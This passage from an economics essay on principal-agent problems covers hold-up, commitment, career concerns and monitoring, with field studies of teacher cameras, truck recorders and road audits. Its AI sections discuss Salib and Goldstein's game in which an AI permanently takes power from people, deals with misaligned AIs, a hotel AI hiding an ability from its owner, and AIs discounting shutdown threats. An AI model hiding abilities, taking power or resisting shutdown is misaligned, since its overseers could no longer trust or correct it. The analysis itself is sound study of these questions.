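If the owner could observe the builder's type, the builder could no longer hide it. She would offer a type 20 builder 7 for each of the two kitchens, and it would save 4 on each. That is efficient, but she would take the builder's gains from the first kitchen onwards. The builder would get only what it could earn elsewhere, which is what it had been trying to avoid.

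### When the principal takes the return on an investment

Taking the builder's gains wasted nothing, because the builder's ability did not depend on keeping them. But an agent that has to spend money to become more able may not do so if it expects the principal to take the gains.

Suppose the owner wants an order of furniture worth 20 to her. It would cost the supplier 12 to make, or 4 if the supplier first spent 3 on a machine that is useful only for her orders. The machine would cut the production cost by 8, for a net gain of 5. But if the owner sees the supplier's cost and then dictates the price, she will offer 4 to a supplier that has the machine and 12 to one that doesn't. She would capture the full saving of 8 and the supplier would lose the 3 it spent, so the supplier won't buy the machine.

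This is the hold-up problem that the chef and the hotel owner faced over the restaurant, but harsher because one side now has all the bargaining power. A binding promise to pay 7 would solve it. The supplier would buy the machine and break even, and the owner would earn 13 instead of 8. If the promise were not binding, the owner could save 3 by cutting the price to 4 once the supplier had the machine.

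This promise may be unnecessary if the customer can't see how much the supplier has invested. *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (Gul 2001) studies a buyer who invests in secret before a seller names a price. The same reasoning applies to a supplier who invests in secret before a customer names the price. If the customer can make repeated offers in quick succession, the supplier invests efficiently, even though it has no bargaining power and no contract.

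The supplier gains from the machine only because the owner can't tell whether it has one. If the supplier refuses a low price, she has reason to think it has no machine, and she soon offers more. A supplier with the machine can therefore hold out for a better price. On average, holding out earns it just enough to cover the 3 it spent on the machine, and the owner keeps the rest of the gain.

The owner also has to be able to improve her offer. Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2016) explain in *Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency* that Gul finds hidden investment no more efficient than visible investment when there is only a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the furniture example, the supplier would buy the machine half the time, and the owner would offer 12 three times in eight and 4 otherwise. The supplier would break even, and the owner would still earn only 8 because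 her low offers would sometimes lose her the order.

| | How often the supplier buys the machine | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| She can promise a price of 7 | Always | 13 |
| She sees the cost, then sets the price | Never | 8 |
| She can't see it and makes one offer | Half the time | 8 |
| She can't see it and makes rapid offers | Almost always | Almost 13 |

Krähmer (2024), in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, finds that secrecy helps even with a single offer if each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the supplier researches a cheaper method instead of buying a machine, and research that succeeds with probability f costs it 10f². If the owner can't see whether the research succeeded, the supplier chooses a probability of 0.4, the efficient level. The owner offers 12 and earns 8, because the supplier would accept an offer of 4 only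 40 percent of the time, which would earn her 6.4 on average. The supplier keeps a net gain of 1.6. If the owner could see the result, the supplier would do no research.

*Information control in the hold‐up problem* considers cases between these extremes, where someone controls how much the seller learns about the buyer's investment. Limiting the seller's information can always improve on full observation, but it can't achieve the first best.

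### Rulers and the people who keep them in power

A court might hold an owner to her promise to a supplier, but no court can do the same to a ruler unless he creates one. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies a leader who needs captains to fight for him but can reward them only after he has beaten his rivals, when he is tempted to keep the money.

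In Myerson's model, rivals challenge the ruler at random times. Each captain receives an income y for as long as the ruler stays in power and bears a cost c in every battle. A captain will fight only if

y ≥ c(r + λ)/p

where r is the rate at which he discounts future income, λ is the average number of challenges per year and p is the chance of victory.

Suppose the ruler's income is 100 a year, r is 5 percent and a challenge comes once every five years on average. He has an even chance of winning each battle with his captains and no chance without them. If he stops paying them, he keeps all 100 a year until the next challenge, an income worth 400 to him today. If he pays them W a year in total, his position is worth (100 − W)/0.15. He therefore keeps his promises only if W is at most 40.

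Even this assumes that a ruler who cheats one captain loses the support of all of them. Myerson calls a ruler absolute if his captains deal with him separately and can't learn how he treats the others. Such a ruler can cheat them one at a time, while the rest go on fighting without knowing that their chances of victory have fallen. Suppose the odds of victory rise with the ratio of the two sides' numbers to the power of 1.5, which is in the range Myerson finds most interesting. The ruler can then credibly promise to pay only about 33 a year. If he could also replace each cheated captain at no cost, he could credibly promise nothing, and nobody would fight for him.

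Myerson proves that an absolute ruler would always gain from being able to commit himself to a larger force. The ruler can do this by gathering his captains in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them and can abandon him together. They may take even one captain's unexplained absence as a warning. The captains' shared expectations then work like a constitution, because the ruler loses power if he violates them.

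Communication may not be enough if the courtiers are weak. *Accessing the state* argues that institutions constrain a dictator only if they shift real power away from him. Senior government posts can do this because their holders gain money and followers of their own and may eventually be able to overthrow him.

Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, studies a prince whose governors may rebel or secretly enrich themselves. The prince rewards good governors, and the cheapest way is to defer the rewards until he owes as much as they trust him to pay. Over time, high officials can become an entrenched aristocracy with large claims on him. He can also profit by dismissing a governor and selling the vacant office, so someone has to monitor his dismissals.

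If the prince could observe everything his governors did, he would no longer have to reward them for resisting secret corruption. But he might still have to pay for their loyalty, because a governor with his own troops can rebel openly. He would also still be tempted to deny what he owes, which is why the captains in Myerson's earlier model need a court even though they hide nothing about their service.

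Observing the governors would help hold the prince to his promises only if the court could observe them too. The court could then tell whether he dismissed a governor who deserved it or just wanted to sell the office. If only the prince knows what a governor did, he can accuse an honest one of corruption and nobody can contradict him.

### Promises to AI systems

A developer might offer an AI system computing time, or promise never to delete it, in return for honest work. The system is usually in a weaker position than one of Myerson's captains. If the developer resets its memory, it won't know that she has broken her promise. Its copies can't communicate unless she lets them, and she can start a new copy whenever she likes. If she loses nothing by breaking her promise, the self-enforcing contract fails however patient she is.

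In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued that the lack of credible promises could lead to violence. In their model, humanity and an AI system with different goals can each attack or leave the other alone. People attack by shutting the system off or retraining it, and the system attacks by permanently taking power from people. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both prefer peace to mutual attack.

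Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that humans and AIs could both profit from trade. In their example, trade would have to raise the value of peace above 5,000 for each side to remove the incentive to attack a peaceful opponent. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack too, so each side would still need some reason to trust the other.

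The proposal also depends on who enforces the rights. Human courts could refuse to hear an AI system's claim, and a legislature could repeal its rights when honoring them became burdensome. Myerson's argument suggests that the rights would be credible only if someone able to hurt the government wanted it to respect them. Businesses that relied on contracts with AI systems might put that pressure on the government. The systems could also defend their own rights if they had enough power, but many people would consider that power more dangerous than a broken promise.

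Other proposals don't require new legal rights. In 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris discussed making deals with misaligned AI systems that were still too weak to take control. Such a system might reveal its real goals or do useful safety research, and people would later give it something it wanted. Because the system couldn't force them to keep their promise, it would have to judge whether they were likely to. Its evidence is poor, since developers often test AI systems in invented situations, and a real offer may look like another test.

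Lukas Finnveden suggested in the same year that AI companies could reserve a phrase for statements to AI systems that they guarantee are true. This would probably work only if a company had kept to it for years and later systems could learn of any breach. The company would also have to resist using the phrase for false offers in tests, where a believable one would be especially informative.

A principal who can observe an AI system's goals and conduct could avoid making some of these promises by paying first. In the opening example, an owner who paid 4 in advance would risk the agent taking the money and idling. If she could see that it intended to work, and correct it if it didn't, she could pay safely. But paying first works only for rewards that she can't take back. She could give money to a cause that the system valued, but she could break a promise never to delete the system for as long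 as she controlled it.

### A delegate that wants nothing for itself

An AI system that didn't mind work and wanted nothing for itself wouldn't need promises of pay. If the hotel owner asked it to spend 3 of her money to gain 8, it would do so without asking for a share. It would have no reason to hide its ability just to avoid harder work. She also couldn't hold it up, because it would have nothing of its own to lose.

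However, a system can want nothing for itself and still care what happens to people. Suppose a hotel's system cares about guests' privacy and could work out from their bookings which of them are having affairs. If it suspected that the owner would use this ability for blackmail, it might hide the ability from her. Her promise not to misuse it would matter as much to the system as a promise of pay would to a human manager, and her observing the system wouldn't make that promise more credible.

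## When does observing more make the principal worse off?

Observing more may make a principal's promises and threats less believable if she can't bind herself. This can't happen if she can put everything she sees into a binding contract, because she can write one that ignores the extra information. Holmstrom's result that almost any signal about effort is worth using assumes such a contract. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) infers that a principal who is harmed by information about her agent probably can't make the contract depend on everything she observes. In each case below, the principal either can't do this or can't commit herself.

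### A threat the owner won't carry out

Suppose the hotel owner hires a manager for a year and then decides whether to keep him for a second and final year. Half of all managers are able, and at first neither she nor the manager knows whether he is. An able manager has a successful year with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he idles. For other managers, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0. A successful year is worth 100 to the owner. She pays every manager the same fixed wage. The burden of working is 3, and a second year in the job is worth 10 to the manager. No manager works in the second year, because he has nothing left to gain by it.

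If the owner sees only results, she keeps a manager who succeeds and replaces one who fails, because when managers work, two thirds of those who succeed are able, compared with half of new managers and a quarter of those who fail. Working raises the manager's chance of a second year by 0.4, which is worth 4 to him, so he works.

Now suppose she also learns how able he is before she decides. She keeps an able manager even if he fails, because he will bring in 40 on average next year and a new manager only 20. She replaces a less able manager even if he succeeds. The manager's results no longer affect whether he keeps his job, so he idles.

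| What the owner sees | First year | Second year | Total before wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Results and ability, without commitment | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Results and ability, with commitment | 60 | 26 | 86 |

If she could commit, she would promise to dismiss even an able manager who failed, and to keep half of the less able managers who succeeded. This gives a new manager just enough reason to work. Learning his ability therefore raises her payoff by 2 if she can commit, but lowers it by 34 if she can't.

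Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that a principal may find it harder to commit to threats when information about the agent's performance becomes cheaper, because better information makes her refusal to renegotiate less credible. This gives a buyer one reason to prefer an outside supplier to a department of her own firm. If she can't easily check the supplier's excuses, she is more likely to carry out a threat to leave.

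Crémer later found a related effect without hidden effort. *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (2010) shows that reducing the flow of information between principal and agent can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

In the example of the supplier with a hidden cost, the owner could be worse off if she learns early which order the supplier has chosen. She offered it 96 for 16 units or 64 for 8 units. A supplier that chooses the small order reveals that its cost is high, and both sides would then gain by adding four units for 32. But a low-cost supplier that expects this will also choose the small order, sell 12 units for 96, and make 48 instead of 32. To get it to choose the large order, the owner would have to pay 112 for the 16 units, and her average profit would fall from 80 to 76. If she learned the supplier's choice only when the goods arrived, it would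 be too late to add the four units, and she would still earn 80 on average.

### Working to prove ability

People often work hard without any bonus or threat because they want future employers to think well of them. Economists call this motive career concerns. Bengt Holmström circulated the standard model in 1982 and published it in 1999. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrects some mathematical errors in the model but finds that the results are qualitatively the same.

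Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, explain a two-period version. The manager's result this year is

y = θ + a + ε

where θ is his ability, which nobody knows, a is his effort, which only he sees, and ε is luck. Ability and luck both follow bell curves. Employers can see the result but couldn't describe it in a contract beforehand, so this year's wage is fixed. Next year's wage will equal whatever employers then believe his ability to be. He works until

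ψ′(a) = δ × σθ²/(σθ² + σε²)

Here ψ′(a) is the burden of a little more effort, and δ is how much he values next year's wage relative to this year's. The variance σθ² measures how uncertain employers are about his ability, and σε² measures how much luck varies. The fraction is the share of an unexpectedly good result that employers attribute to ability.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the burden of effort is a²/2, so the first-best effort is 1. If both variances are 1, the manager chooses an effort of 0.45. If employers read a reference that reduces the variance of his ability to a third, his effort falls to 0.225. If they know his ability exactly, it falls to 0.

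Employers in this model expect the manager to exert an effort of 0.45 and subtract it from his result before they judge his ability, so his effort doesn't make him look more able than he is. He still has to exert it, because they would subtract 0.45 even if he idled, and he would then look less able than he is.

Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, shows that information about an agent's ability doesn't always weaken incentives. The result requires, among other conditions, that harder work make the agent's output more revealing of ability. But when an employer knows the agent's ability exactly, the agent can't change the employer's opinion of it and has no career motive to work hard.

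Hiding detail about performance can also make an agent work harder. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, a student's ability is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, but she doesn't know which. Her grade is her ability, plus 1 if she works. Working is as bad for her as losing 0.5 in pay, and employers pay her what they think her ability is. If they see her grade, working raises her average pay by only about 0.33, so she idles. If they see only whether she scored at least 1, they expect her to work, so they pay the average ability of 2 for a pass and nothing for a fail. Idling would give her a one-in-three chance of failing and lower her average pay by about 0.67, so she works. However, Dewatripont and colleagues find that full grades produce more effort when ability and luck both follow bell curves.

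### Looking able instead of being right

Prat studies an agent whose effort doesn't matter but who has to use his judgement. Suppose the hotel manager must spend the advertising budget either abroad or at home. Demand is equally likely to be strong in either place, and the hotel fills only if he chooses the one where it is strong. A full hotel is worth 1 to the owner.

The manager receives a private hint about where demand will be strong. If he is able, the hint is always right when demand is strong abroad, but right only half the time when demand is strong at home. If he isn't able, it is right half the time in both cases. He has an even chance of being able but doesn't know whether he is, and he cares only about how able the owner thinks he is.

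Suppose first that she sees only whether the hotel fills. If the manager follows his hint, it fills with probability 5/8. The owner then believes he is able with probability 3/5 if it fills and 1/3 if it doesn't. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for the second figure, but his own probabilities imply 1/3, and the argument holds as long as it is lower than the first.) The manager therefore wants to be right as often as possible. A hint of "home" is right two times in three, so he follows it, and he also follows a hint of "abroad". The owner's expected payoff is 5/8.

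Now suppose she also sees where he advertised. If she expected him to follow his hint, she would believe that he was able with these probabilities:

| | Demand was strong abroad | Demand was strong at home |
|---|---|---|
| He advertised abroad | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He advertised at home | 0 | 1/2 |

An able manager always recognizes strong demand abroad, so a manager who advertised at home when demand was strong abroad must lack ability. When demand is strong at home, the hint is equally likely to point either way whatever the manager's ability, so neither choice reveals anything about it. Advertising abroad therefore never makes him look worse than advertising at home, and sometimes makes him look better.

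A manager whose hint is "home" knows that demand is strong abroad with probability 1/3. The owner will on average believe he is able with probability 1/3 if he follows the hint and 5/9 if he ignores it. He therefore advertises abroad whatever his hint is. Once the owner realizes this, she can't infer anything from his choice. The hotel fills half the time, so her payoff falls to 1/2, and she still doesn't know whether he is able.

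The manager has a reason to impress the owner whether or not she sees his choice. If she sees only the result, he can impress her only by being right, which is also what she wants. But seeing his choice as well lets him impress her by choosing what an able manager is more likely to choose, even when his own information favors a different option.

In Prat's model, seeing the agent's choice is harmful only if one hint is much stronger evidence that he is able than the other. If an able manager also recognized strong demand at home at least three times in four, he would follow his hint even if the owner could see his choice. Seeing it would then help her judge him without making his choice worse.

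Prat connects his result to a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which found that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund investors discuss strategy with the people who run their money, while mutual fund investors typically look only at yearly returns. The difference in returns fits the theory, but Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny considered close monitoring as only one of several explanations.

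*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that observing only consequences can also hurt the principal when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a hotel manager smells gas and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a leak. Clearing the hotel costs the owner 1, and ignoring a leak costs her 100, so she wants him to clear the hotel. But if she will find out whether there was a leak, and he mainly wants her to see that he was right, he may ignore the smell because there is a 90 percent chance that there is no leak.

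Fox and Van Weelden also find that when one state of the world is much more likely than the other, the principal should see either the expert's action or its consequences, but not both.

An agent may also manipulate the evidence. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) considers a principal who watches a project's performance figures and decides when to end the project, while the agent can inflate the figures at a cost. When the figures contain little noise, the agent of a bad project may inflate them so much that the principal learns less, so she may do better with noisier figures.

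### When the owner can see the agent's type

Career concerns and conformism both depend on the owner's uncertainty about the manager. If she could observe his ability directly, his choice of where to advertise could not change her opinion of it. He would have no reason to ignore a hint, but also no reason to work hard to impress her.

If the principal could observe the manager's effort as well as his ability, she could pay him for effort to replace the career concerns that no longer motivate him. In Holmström's model, such a contract would raise effort to 1, more than twice the level that career concerns produced. If she could observe only his ability, she would get better decisions, but he would work less.

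To avoid the problem Prat describes, the owner has to observe the trait the agent is trying to prove. If she knew exactly how capable an AI system was but not what its goals were, the system might still choose the action that looked most loyal, even when it had evidence that a more suspicious-looking one would serve her better.

In Crémer's model, by contrast, the owner's problem gets worse as she learns more. In the two-year example, the threat of dismissal worked only because a failure made her doubt the manager's ability. If she knows he is able, she keeps him even after watching him idle all year, because he is still worth 40 to her next year and a new manager is worth only 20. She could solve this by paying him 3 extra for working if she could make his pay depend on his effort, but not if she can only threaten to dismiss him.

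With an AI system, the equivalent threat is to shut it down. A system that knows its owner depends on it has little reason to believe the threat. The owner may not need it if she can have a shirking system retrained, but retraining might be expensive or damage the abilities that make the system worth keeping.

### Promising not to look

The owner in Prat's example would like to promise not to find out where the manager advertised. But once he has placed the advertisements, she always gains by looking, because his choice helps her decide whether to keep him. Prat notes that the owner is most tempted to look when one choice would be much better evidence of ability than the other, which is also when she most needs that promise.

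The principal could promise to ignore what she sees. Zhu (2019), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, explains why an agent might not believe that promise if only she sees the evidence. Suppose she can make an agent work only by threatening a punishment that hurts the agent without benefiting her, and the burden of working is 2. One alarm goes off 21 percent of the time if the agent idles and 1 percent if it works. Another goes off 90 percent of the time if it idles and 50 percent if it works.

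| | Punishment needed | Average loss to an agent that works |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that rarely goes off | 10 | 0.1 |
| Alarm that often goes off | 5 | 2.5 |

With the frequent alarm, the owner can use a smaller punishment because the alarm responds more to idleness, but she punishes a hardworking agent half the time. Once the contract limits how severely she can punish the agent, she can get more work by using the frequent alarm. The agent expects this and insists on a contract that leaves her little power to punish. In one of Zhu's models, adding this kind of information to a good monitoring system leaves the owner with no power to punish, and effort falls to zero.

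Zhu finds that the principal can avoid this by collecting information less often. Collecting it continuously and reading it later doesn't help, because she still gets the same kind of information, and in Zhu's model the delay makes matters worse.

Cowen and Glazer (1996) argue in *More monitoring can induce less effort* that an organization may also deliberately assign monitoring to someone who is poorly informed. They consider pay that drops sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level. Suppose a manager loses his bonus if the owner counts more than ten days of absence. He can safely take ten days if she counts exactly, but he may take only seven if she might count three too many. She wouldn't need the inaccurate count if she could lower the limit, so its benefit also depends on a restriction on the contract.

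A law can also enforce a promise not to look. Prat reports that more than thirty countries have open government codes and that all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still making a decision. In Sweden, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. His model supports this timing, because an agent has less reason to conform when people can judge the results as well as the choice.

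An owner who promised not to look at what her AI system did would have to stop recording its actions or give control of the records to someone she couldn't overrule. If she stopped recording, she couldn't find out later why the system had charged a guest twice.

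## What happened when real principals began to observe effort?

According to the models so far, once a principal can see an agent's effort and pay for it directly, the agent should work harder and its pay should depend less on results. The agent should lose any rent it earned because its effort was hidden, and the combined surplus of principal and agent should rise by the amount that hidden effort had wasted.

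Researchers can rarely test this with ordinary business records, because they can't see hidden effort any better than the employer can. In a laboratory, they can observe effort and hold everything else constant.

### A laboratory test

Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, had 754 students at the University of Cologne play principals and agents. Each pair interacted once, anonymously and for real money. They could agree on a project or take 5 each. High effort cost the agent 4 and brought the principal 26 with probability 5/6 and 14 otherwise. Since low effort always brought her 14, high effort raised the pair's average joint payoff from 14 to 20. They took turns making offers, and each extra round reduced their earnings by about 1 percent.

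In some pairs, the contract fixed the agent's effort and the computer enforced it, while in others the agent chose it in secret. Some pairs could make pay depend on the result. In the rest, only the principal learned the result, so the contract could set only a flat wage.

If the players are risk neutral and pay can depend on the result, hidden effort should do no harm. The agent will work if its pay is at least 4.8 higher after a good result than after a bad one, because 5/6 × 4.8 = 4. With a flat wage, an agent whose effort is hidden should idle.

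| | High effort | Principal's average profit | Agent's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay can depend on the result, effort hidden | 61% | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Pay can depend on the result, effort visible | 81% | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Flat wage, effort hidden | 6% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Flat wage, effort visible | 70% | 10.7 | 7.2 |

With a flat wage, the results were close to what the theory predicts. Making effort visible raised the pair's joint payoff by about 4, and the principal received the entire gain.

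When pay could depend on the result, hidden effort did more harm than predicted. Agents mostly responded to their contracts as the theory predicts. Of the 32 agents whose pay rose by at least 4.8 after a good result, 27 worked, and of the 11 whose pay rose by less, 10 idled. But the contracts in those 11 pairs gave the agent too little reason to work, and another three pairs never reached an agreement.

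Hoppe and Schmitz also let some pairs send each other messages. Where pay could depend on the result, messages raised the rate of high effort to 81 percent when effort was hidden, which was not significantly different from the 87 percent when it was visible. They suggest that some principals had doubted whether the agent understood its own incentives, and that a message could resolve that doubt.

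Messages also increased effort when the wage was flat and effort was hidden, raising the rate of high effort from 6 to 40 percent. The theory predicts no effect here, because an agent that cares only about money would break any promise to work hard. About two thirds of the conversations that led to high effort contained a promise, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the others.

Pay depended only slightly less on results when effort was visible. The most common contract then paid 15 after a good result and 9 after a bad one, compared with 15 and 7 when effort was hidden. The first contract leaves each side with 11 after a good result and 5 after a bad one, so they share the risk equally, as two risk-averse people might want.

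The experiment can't show whether observation removes a rent, because the agent's share depended on how well it bargained with the principal. It also tested observation and enforcement together, because an agent whose effort was visible had no chance to disobey. Most employers don't get that much power from a camera.

### Cameras for teachers

In 2003, Seva Mandir, which runs one-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, had a teacher absence rate of 44 percent. It gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan 2011, *Incentives Work*). A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded the time. A day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

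Seva Mandir also changed how it paid these teachers. They received 500 rupees a month for up to ten days of attendance and 50 for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools still received a flat 1,000 rupees and the usual warnings about absence. Over the next 30 months, unannounced visitors found 21 percent of teachers absent in the schools with cameras and 42 percent in the others.

The trial doesn't directly show whether the cameras or the new pay made the difference, because no school got one without the other. But the timing of teachers' absences suggests that pay mattered. A teacher who had missed most of the month could no longer reach an eleventh day, so coming to school earned him nothing more, although the camera would still have recorded his absence. These teachers became more likely to attend as soon as a new month began. Attendance didn't jump in this way among teachers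 who had already passed ten days.

Duflo and colleagues also built a model of how teachers decide each day whether to work. With the bonus set to zero, their preferred versions of the model predicted about the same attendance as in the comparison schools, which suggests that the cameras alone had almost no effect. That conclusion is only as reliable as the model. When Seva Mandir later offered 70 rupees for each day after the twelfth, those versions predicted between 17.8 and 20.2 days of work a month, and teachers worked 17.4.

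The result still makes sense. Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the study, so a teacher on a flat wage would have risked little by being absent, even with a camera recording attendance. The cameras were useful because they let Seva Mandir pay for attendance. Similarly, the hotel owner gained from watching her builder only if she could vary the fee based on what she saw.

Most of the gain went to the pupils, who received about 30 percent more days of teaching. After a year, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher than in the comparison schools. The teachers worked 17 days a month instead of 13 for the same average pay of roughly 1,000 rupees a month, although those who rarely missed a day earned more than before. Duflo and colleagues calculate that Seva Mandir could have got the same attendance for 22 percent less by paying 75 rupees for each day after the twenty-first, because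 it would have paid less for days that teachers would have worked anyway.

Cameras recorded attendance but not teaching, yet visitors found that teachers in open schools were as likely to be teaching if the school had a camera as if it did not. Models with several tasks suggest that teachers might instead have turned up and done nothing. Teachers said in interviews that they spent little time preparing lessons, so teaching was probably little extra work once they had walked to school.

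The benefit lasted but shrank. In the fourth year, attendance was 72 percent in the schools with cameras and 61 percent in the others.

### Tracking devices in minibuses and trucks

In Nairobi, many minibus drivers owe the owner a set sum and keep the remaining fares. Drivers therefore have good reason to collect fares but little reason to spare the vehicle, because the owner pays for repairs. In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted minibuses with tracking devices and let randomly selected owners see the data on an app. *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (2019), an earlier version of the study, describes 255 minibuses and devices that tracked their location, daily productivity and safety.

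The owners who could see the data changed their drivers' terms. *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2020), another version of the paper, reports that they asked for a smaller sum in return for more effort and less risky driving. Drivers worked longer hours and did less of the kind of driving that leads to repairs. The owners' costs fell and their profits rose.

The gain therefore came from new terms as well as more work and less damage. The drivers received part of it because they owed a smaller sum, but whether they were better off depends on how much they minded the longer hours. An owner can change the sum he asks for next week without going to court, so he can act on the information from the devices even if weak legal institutions stop him from credibly punishing bad driving. In a post on a World Bank blog, Kelley gave such institutions as one reason the devices might have achieved little.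 The other was that owners might not know how to use the information.

Before on-board computers spread in the late 1980s and early 1990s, an American trucking company knew little more than whether its truck had arrived on time. A driver could speed, which wore out the engine, and then take a long break. One solution was for the driver to own the truck, because he would then pay for the wear himself. But a driver who owned his truck could also refuse a return load, which made the company's trips harder to plan.

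Trip recorders, a type of on-board computer that cost about $500 in 1992, logged a truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) compared government surveys of trucks from 1987 and 1992 and found that fewer drivers owned their trucks where companies had adopted on-board computers. This change was strongest on long hauls, where drivers had the most opportunity to speed. Trucks with computers also had better fuel economy, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for drivers who owned their trucks.

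This is the clearest support for the prediction that pay will depend less on results. A driver who owns his truck has a large stake in its condition, and companies relied less on that stake once they could see how he drove. But companies chose whether to buy the computers, and one that had already decided to replace its owner-drivers with employees would have had more reason to do so.

Much of what trucking companies gained from on-board computers had nothing to do with drivers' effort. The more advanced ones showed dispatchers where each truck was and let them message its driver. Hubbard (2003) estimates in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* that by 1997 these computers had increased capacity utilization by 13 percent among the trucks that had them and by 3 percent across the industry. Hubbard attributes this to better communication and better decisions about where to send trucks,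 which would have helped even a company whose drivers fully shared its aims.

Baker and Hubbard find in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* that computer features improving drivers' incentives led manufacturers and other shippers to use their own trucks more, while features improving coordination led them to hire outside carriers.

### Audits of Indonesian roads

Observation may also reduce theft. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Normally, about 4 percent of such projects were audited. Olken randomly chose some of the villages, and their officials were told before construction began that the government would certainly audit their projects.

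To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Others asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages that had not been promised an audit, 27.7 percent of the money was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected one. The reduction was about the same whether auditors came during construction or only afterwards, so it seems to have been caused by the threat of an audit rather than by any corrections the auditors made.

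Officials stole where it was hardest to check. The prices they reported were nearly accurate, but they exaggerated quantities, because anyone can look up the price of gravel but few people can tell how much of it lies under a road. The audits also appear to have shifted some corruption elsewhere. Auditors didn't check who worked on the project, and in the audited villages more jobs went to relatives of the officials in charge. Olken notes that officials might have had better reasons for this, such as trusting their relatives to work hard.

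Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors noticed signs of the problem, since the villages they gave worse administrative scores also had more money missing. But like the hotel owner with the cold front desk, they could see more than they could prove. They reported some fault in 90 percent of villages, but it was usually a breach of procedure, such as a missing receipt, and they rarely found anything that would convict an official.

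An official could still suffer when auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of the money went missing in those villages.

He also estimates who gained and lost from an audit:

| | Change per village |
|---|---|
| Better road, higher wages and other spending | +$1,213 |
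| Money that officials no longer stole | −$468 |
| Cost of the audit, including villagers' time and the burden of taxes | −$500 |
| Net gain | +$245 |

The villagers gained much more than the officials lost because theft was wasteful. Olken assumes that a road built with too little material wears out sooner, so each dollar of stolen material costs the village $3.41 in lost benefits. Without that assumption, the audits' benefit is closer to their cost, because they recovered $468 of stolen money and cost the project $335.

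He suspects that a lower chance of an audit might have been better value for money. The cost of audits rises in proportion to their number, but most of the benefit might come from the first quarter or half of them. He cites a 2002 study of call center workers, which found that each increase in monitoring achieved less than the last.

It also mattered who did the observing. In some villages, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for their spending. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent but reduced only the theft of wages, which make up a small part of the cost. Workers have more reason to catch an official taking their wages because they get their own money back, whereas the whole village shares the benefit when someone catches an official stealing gravel.

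### When control lowered effort

Some studies have instead found that control can reduce effort. In a laboratory game that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported in 2006, an agent chose how many of its 120 points to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. The principal could set a minimum or leave the choice entirely to the agent. Agents gave 17.5 points on average with a minimum of 10, compared with 23 when left free. Many agents said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 was high enough to roughly offset this reaction, so agents gave about as much as when left free.

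This evidence is about restricting an agent rather than observing one, because the principal saw exactly what the agent gave in either case. It may also be weaker than it first appeared, because Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the game with the lower minimums in 2012 and found that resentment was usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

Ethan Bernstein's 2012 study examined the effects of observation itself at a very large mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see the whole factory floor. When Bernstein had curtains hung around a few assembly lines, those lines produced roughly 10 to 15 percent more. Workers had found quicker ways to do their jobs, but they hid them whenever a manager could see because the methods departed from the official procedure. Behind the curtains, they could use these methods and try out others.

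The managers could observe the workers' effort but didn't know, as the workers did, which methods were best. The workers had little reason to share this knowledge with managers who might punish them for breaking the rules. An owner who paid for output and ignored how the phones were made could have let managers watch the floor without this loss, if the workers had believed she would keep to that policy.

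### How far this applies to AI systems

The field principals still saw very little. A time-stamped photograph proves that a teacher was at school but not how well he taught, and a trip recorder doesn't record why the driver sped. None of the devices measured an agent's type, such as how much a teacher disliked the walk to school. These studies are good evidence that effort or honesty usually improves when a principal sees more and can act on it, but they can't show how much agency cost would remain if she saw everything.

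The agents were also people. Students kept promises that cost them money, village heads feared embarrassment at a meeting, and factory workers hid shortcuts from their managers. An AI system may have none of these motives, or may imitate them because it learned from human writing.

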